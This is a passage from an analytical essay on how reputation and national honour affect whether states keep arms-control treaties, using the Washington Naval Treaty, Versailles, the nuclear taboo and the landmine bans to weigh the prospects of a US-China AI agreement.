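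China also stayed out of the INF Treaty and refused to join talks on a successor to New START. A government willing to sign any treaty and then cheat might have joined. A more careful cheat would avoid treaties with strong inspections and sign those without them, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. If Dodge and Hochberg are right, Beijing should welcome an AI agreement that nobody can check and resist one with inspectors. Its response to a detailed inspection proposal would therefore be better evidence of whether it intends to comply than its willingness to sign.

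China has its own reasons to doubt American promises. In 1982 the United States said it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually, but ten years later it agreed to sell the island 150 fighter aircraft. China was also a party to the Iran deal that Trump abandoned. In September 2025, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and China's commerce ministry accused it of undermining the talks. American officials can answer some of these complaints. The 1982 statement was not a treaty, and they say it depended on China's peaceful conduct towards Taiwan. But Dodge and Hochberg's claim that the United States obeys the agreements it is in wouldn't reassure a Chinese official who expects it to leave.

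This distrust weakens reputation as a restraint between the two governments. If each already expects the other to break its word, neither has much reputation left to lose with the other, as in the bottom row of the first table. Each might still care what third countries think. Washington needs the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to support its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and Beijing wants other governments to join the World AI Cooperation Organization it has proposed. Either could lose some of that support if it were publicly proven to have broken an agreement. It would probably lose much less if the accusation rested on secret intelligence, as the early American case against Russia's 9M729 missile did.

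## Does national honour make states keep their word or break it?

National honour is a government's concern to live up to its own standards and to be treated as an equal. A government might keep a promise out of honour even if it has no good reputation to lose. A breach harms a state's reputation only if others find out, whereas honour should restrain a government even when it is certain nobody will find out. Other states can also offend a government's honour, by insulting it or ranking it below its rivals, even when it has done nothing wrong.

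In *Honor for Us*, the philosopher Sessions distinguishes several senses of honour. "Commitment honour" means keeping promises and agreements, and should lead a government to keep its word even when that has become inconvenient. "Positional honour" comes from standing above others, and may lead a government to abandon a promise that places it below a rival.

In *Honor, Symbols, and War*, O'Neill uses game theory to study honour, prestige, insults and apologies, including their part in arms control. A simple calculation in the same spirit shows how the two kinds of honour can conflict. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 3 a year from mutual restraint, 5 from cheating on a partner who complies and 1 from an open race. Suppose a government's leaders lose *H* in self-respect if they cheat, even if nobody finds out. If *H* is more than 2, they won't cheat on a partner who complies.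 Now suppose the terms humiliate them, which lowers the value of each year they stay from 3 to 3 − *I*. If *I* is 2.5, they will withdraw and race openly, however large *H* is, because racing is worth 1 and a lawful exit breaks no promise.

Positional honour has often been a motive for war. Lebow (2013), in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests*, classified the motives behind 94 wars involving great or rising powers since 1648. He found that standing was a primary or secondary motive in 62 of them. Security played a part in 19, revenge in 11 and material interest in 8, and some wars had more than one motive. Lebow thinks that the people who run states or identify with them feel better about themselves when their country does well. His counts depend on his reading of leaders' motives, and they concern starting wars, so they are only indirect evidence about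 keeping treaties. Lebow also thinks that countries can now win standing peacefully, though he argues in *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025) that great powers were among the last to learn that war no longer brings it.

Commitment honour is harder to observe, because governments seldom reveal what they would do if sure of secrecy. Soldiers may treat prisoners well "because that's what makes us different", as the Lieber Institute puts it, but they may also hope for respect in return, a motive closer to reputation. Soviet leaders expected to keep their germ weapons programme secret when they expanded it, and honour didn't stop them.

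### A ruler's word

Rulers in early modern Europe often swore to their treaties in person, so a breach dishonoured the ruler himself. In January 1526 Francis I of France, then a prisoner of the Emperor Charles V, swore to give up Burgundy and promised as a knight to return to captivity if he failed. Two of his young sons took his place as hostages. Once free, Francis kept Burgundy and argued that a promise made in prison didn't bind him. Charles accused him of acting dishonourably, and the two exchanged challenges to a duel that never took place.

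Charles evidently didn't think honour was enough, since he also asked for hostages. Modern treaty law recognises a form of Francis's excuse that he was coerced. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties binds states to their agreements but voids any treaty obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force.

### The nuclear taboo

No nuclear power has accepted a general ban on using its weapons, but none has used one in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald develops the argument she made with Price that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this restraint. She attributes much of it to a norm, a shared standard of acceptable conduct that brings shame or condemnation when broken.

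Some of the best evidence for the nuclear taboo comes from officials who resented it. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". The evidence from the 1991 Gulf War is more ambiguous. General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops in the desert. They found that it would take many small nuclear weapons to seriously damage one armoured division. Powell wrote in his memoirs that the results unnerved him and that he had the study destroyed. He may have felt the taboo, but he had also learned from the study that the weapons would be of little use.

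In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether ordinary Americans share the taboo against using nuclear weapons. They asked people to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success. When the conventional strike was equally likely to work, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 70%, about 39% did, and at 45% just over half did.

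Sagan and Valentino surveyed Americans on a harsher choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, the United States could invade Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% did when it would kill two million.

These answers fit a mild aversion to nuclear weapons, but not a strict taboo, in which people refuse even to weigh the benefits. If people had cared only about destroying the laboratory, roughly half should have chosen the nuclear missiles when both options were equally good, but only a fifth did. Answering a survey is much easier than ordering an attack, and Tannenwald's argument is mostly about officials, who may feel the taboo more strongly than voters do. But a president who wanted to use the bomb could probably expect more public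 support than her theory implies, at least at first.

### Landmines and cluster bombs

Campaigners against landmines and cluster bombs set out to stigmatise these weapons. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million of them. A second treaty, opened for signature in 2008, bans cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets that may lie unexploded for years. Wan and colleagues credit its success to how states negotiated it. The states agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no single state had a veto, and brought in campaign groups. The treaty gained 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

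Wan and colleagues claim that the ban has damaged the reputations of states that use cluster munitions, though they don't measure the damage. There is some evidence of a stigma in states that haven't joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, partly because of the political climate. The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention on landmines either, but it hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the Gulf War. Stigma did not keep either weapon out of the war in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, and the United States supplied Ukraine with them in 2023 and with anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine belongs to the Ottawa Convention.

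In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Russia had never joined, so they had given up a weapon that their most likely enemy kept. Their parliaments showed little sign of shame. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave, and Poland's lower house voted 413 to 15. In March of that year, Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty.

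The promise probably had some effect. Finland joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines, which it would have had little reason to do if it had meant to cheat. All five countries gave the required six months' notice and left openly. That fits the calculation above, in which honour stops a government from cheating but not from leaving. Concern for allies, voters and their reputation for obeying the law could also explain why they left openly. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, and its foreign minister warned that a weaker commitment would make it easier for others to use mines again. However, Finland's border with Russia is more than six times as long as Norway's, so Norway was less tempted to leave.

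### Five battleships to three

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the total weight of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 each. The treaty also limited new battleships to 35,000 tons, mostly halted their construction for ten years, and stopped the powers from strengthening most of their Pacific bases.

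The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's confidence that it would soon hear "from one source or another" if a rival was building a battleship. The French thought it hard to lay down a warship "without the world knowing it". Spies couldn't detect a small excess in a ship's weight, but the Admiralty expected a large one to become obvious. American officials thought inspections might do harm by showing the Japanese too much about the defences of the Philippines.

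Verification was therefore a minor problem, and the dispute was about rank. According to the Japan Society, Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength since 1907. Its planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50% stronger than the defender to win. By that rule, if Japan had 70% of American tonnage, the American fleet would be only 43% stronger (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43) and should fail. At 60%, the American fleet would be 67% stronger and could win.

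The Japanese navy split over the ratio. Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, whose followers became known as the fleet faction, called the American terms "outrageous". He thought a sovereign country had a right to an equal navy, so even 70% was a concession. The navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, led what became the treaty faction. He agreed his subordinate was right "if viewed only from the standpoint of naval defense", but he wanted good relations with Washington and London. He also knew Japan couldn't win a building race, because it could hardly afford its own programme and only the United States could lend it the money.

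Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, argues that honour helped Japan's civilian leaders and the treaty faction to accept the lower number of battleships. They wanted Japan to rank among the "civilised" Western powers, and thought signing beside Britain and the United States would achieve this better than having a few more ships. The manner of the negotiations also helped, with Japan's delegates reporting that the Americans had tried "not to hurt our feelings or honor".

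This was more than a rationalisation after the event, because Japan kept to the bargain despite serious insults. In 1919 the Western powers had refused to put a statement of racial equality into the League of Nations Covenant. In 1924 the United States banned Japanese immigration, which set off protests across Japan. Japan's foreign minister played the matter down, and Japan took part in the next two naval conferences, so humiliation alone did not make it abandon the agreement. As late as September 1928, a navy research committee reported that most of the navy thought the Washington system had benefited Japan.

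States had reasons for restraint besides prestige. The share of Japanese government spending that went on armaments fell from 47.8% in 1920 to 28.4% in 1930, which pleased finance ministers regardless of their views on rank. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) argues that the treaty merely followed the political direction in all three main capitals. Britain, for example, had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume that there would be no great war for ten years. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the treaty was deep compared with the admirals' building plans, but shallower compared with what legislatures were likely to fund.

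### Why Japan left

The next treaty, signed in London in April 1930, extended the limits to smaller ships. The figures for these ships come from a Japanese destroyer captain's memoir, in Far Outliers' *Effects of Arms Control on Japan, 1930* (2016).

| Type of ship | Japan's limit as a share of the American one |
|---|---|
| Battleships | 60%, as before |
| Heavy cruisers | 62% |
| Light cruisers | 70% |
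| Destroyers | 70% |
| Submarines | 100% |

Japan's overall ratio for the smaller ships was about 69%, almost exactly what the navy had demanded. Crowds in Tokyo cheered the returning negotiators, but many naval officers were furious. They had a practical complaint, because heavy cruisers mattered most to the navy's war plans. But Kato Kanji cared mainly about national prestige, and in his view a slightly better ratio still marked Japan as inferior.

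Over the next four years, the treaty faction lost control. The Great Depression ruined many Japanese farmers and workers and discredited the leaders who had promised prosperity through cooperation with the West. The army seized Manchuria in 1931. Young naval officers and army cadets murdered the prime minister in May 1932, and much of the public treated them as heroes. In 1933 and 1934 a new navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced out the senior officers who had supported the treaties.

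In October 1934 Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all three navies. The other powers might have granted equality in principle while each agreed to build less than the maximum. Japan's ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, rejected this arrangement as "a disguised continuance of the ratio system". He had himself negotiated the 1930 compromise with the Americans.

On December 29 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. Its ambassador in Washington, Saito, asked for a "just, fair and adequate" replacement (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). He told reporters that Japan would scrap half its navy if the three powers accepted a common limit (Press Association, *Naval Treaty Denounced*). The American secretary of state, Hull, regretted the decision but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (Hull 1934,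 *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*).

Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year. In November 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, almost twice the old maximum weight. Japan was therefore fairly correct in its treatment of the battleship limits. According to a U.S. State Department telegram from this period, Japan had a legal right to leave the naval treaty but acted illegally in breaking the Nine Power Treaty, which protected China's territory. As with poison gas, Japan was more careful with Western powers than with a neighbour it looked down on.

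Changed security aims explain Japan's exit at least as well as wounded honour does. Once Japan had taken Manchuria and some of its officers wanted more, a fleet that could keep the Americans out of Asia became far more valuable. Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, thought that expansionists in the armed forces wanted to dominate East Asia and beyond (*The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, 1934). He noticed that the navy claimed it couldn't defend the country with less than parity, while the Japanese press boasted that the navy could already beat the Americans. Grew was a shrewd observer, but he wrongly expected Japan to compromise once the United States had built up to its treaty limits.

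Equal naval limits would have given Japan a military advantage as well as equal honour. The American delegate, Davis, argued in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that "equal armaments do not insure equal security". The United States had two oceans to guard and Britain had an empire, while Japan could keep its fleet close to home. A common limit would therefore have made Japan dominant in its own waters. Japan's demand for parity is poor evidence of its motive, because an offended country and an expansionist one would both have asked for it.

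The navy also worked to make the public feel insulted. *Return to great power competition* traces a public relations campaign that began after the Washington conference, in which journalists friendly to each faction argued its case. When Matsudaira blamed Japanese hostility to the ratio on the 1924 immigration law, President Roosevelt called the complaint a "smoke screen". But leaders usually stir up feelings that people already have, and Japanese anger about the law was real.

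Oh's account best explains the timing. The insults came in 1919 and 1924, but Japan broke with the system only after the Depression and the murders had removed the people who saw restraint as a source of status. Survivors could be in danger too, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* shows. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister, opposed higher naval spending even without a treaty, and rebel soldiers killed him in February 1936. Japan's leaders cared about honour throughout, but their idea of what it required changed as power changed hands.

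### Germany and the Treaty of Versailles

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and forbade it to have tanks, submarines or a military air force. Germany signed under the threat of invasion, and German nationalists called the treaty a *Diktat*, an imposed peace. Like Francis I, many officers felt that a promise made under duress didn't bind them, and some thought honour required them to evade the treaty.

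Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles began long before Hitler came to power. The army hid its forbidden general staff inside an office with a harmless name. A German-backed firm in the Netherlands designed submarines from 1922, and German pilots and tank crews trained secretly in the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman note that the British and French believed Allied supervision inside Germany had worked. It did limit what the army could do at home, but the inspectors couldn't monitor sites abroad, such as the airfield at Lipetsk, south of Moscow.

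The preamble to the Treaty of Versailles's military terms described German disarmament as a first step towards limits for all nations. The other powers never took comparable steps, which gave Germans a fair complaint about unequal treatment. In December 1932 Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted that Germany should have equal rights within a system that gave security to everyone. Germany still broke the treaty's limits, which suggests that inequality was not the whole problem. Hitler took office the next month, left the disarmament conference in October 1933, and announced in March 1935 that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription.

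His next move is even harder to explain by honour. In June 1935 he agreed with Britain to limit the German navy to 35% of British strength, a much lower ratio than the one Japan had just rejected. Germany could apparently accept an unequal limit if it had negotiated it freely. But Hitler also gave up little, because German shipyards would need years to reach the limit, and he hoped the agreement would keep Britain out of his way in Europe. He renounced it in April 1939, when it no longer served him.

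Resentment of Versailles helped Hitler win support, and it made evasion respectable among officers who considered themselves men of their word. But Hitler's aims, which included conquering land in Eastern Europe, went far beyond equality, and fairer arms limits would not have satisfied them. The evasions of the 1920s are therefore better evidence than his later breaches that an imposed treaty can turn honour against compliance. Even then, honour wasn't the only motive, since Germany had a real interest in being able to defend itself against France and Poland.

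### Equal treatment in AI diplomacy

American policy openly describes AI as a contest for rank. An executive order of January 2025 makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House titled its AI Action Plan of that July *Winning the Race*. China's statements emphasise equality. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that countries of every size and strength should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and objects to exclusive groups that hold others back. This language also suits China's interests, since equal access would give it the advanced chips that Washington denies it.

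China has already used something close to Japan's argument in nuclear diplomacy. When the Trump administration pressed China to join US-Russian nuclear talks in 2020, the Chinese official Fu Cong replied that China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this wouldn't happen. China had a few hundred warheads and the United States several thousand, so proportional cuts would have kept China's arsenal inferior.

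A ratio would be even harder to accept in AI. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. An agreement that froze chip holdings in those proportions would set a ratio of 5:1, far worse for China than 5:3 was for Japan. Epoch's data were incomplete, and China has reason to hide what it has, but the estimates would have to be very wrong to change this conclusion.

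The draft by Scher and colleagues would set the same cap on new training runs for American and Chinese companies, so neither country would be insulted by a lower number. The two governments would also sit on its council as equals. That might give Beijing the kind of standing that Kato Tomosaburo wanted for Japan. But Davis's objection still applies, because equal rules don't produce equal security. American companies would keep their better models and have more chips to run them on, so Beijing might think the cap froze the American lead. Washington might think it had given up its best chance to extend that lead.

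Both sides could resent the same terms, as they did in 1922. Kato Kanji called the ratio outrageous, while an American critic in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) called the treaty "an unprecedented naval victory" for Japan and dismissed the argument over the ratio as a cloud of dust.

Negotiators could reduce the insult with little effort by describing a deal carefully. An American president who announced that he had locked in American dominance would make it harder for Xi Jinping to defend the agreement at home, even if its terms were equal. Export controls are a more serious obstacle, because Beijing sees them as an attempt to keep China down and they also do practical damage. Japan's conduct after 1924 suggests that a government can accept limits despite a grievance of this kind if its leaders think the agreement raises their country's standing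 and have enough authority to overrule those who disagree. Kato Tomosaburo had that authority in 1922, but he died the following year, and Japan never found another admiral who could control the fleet faction for long.
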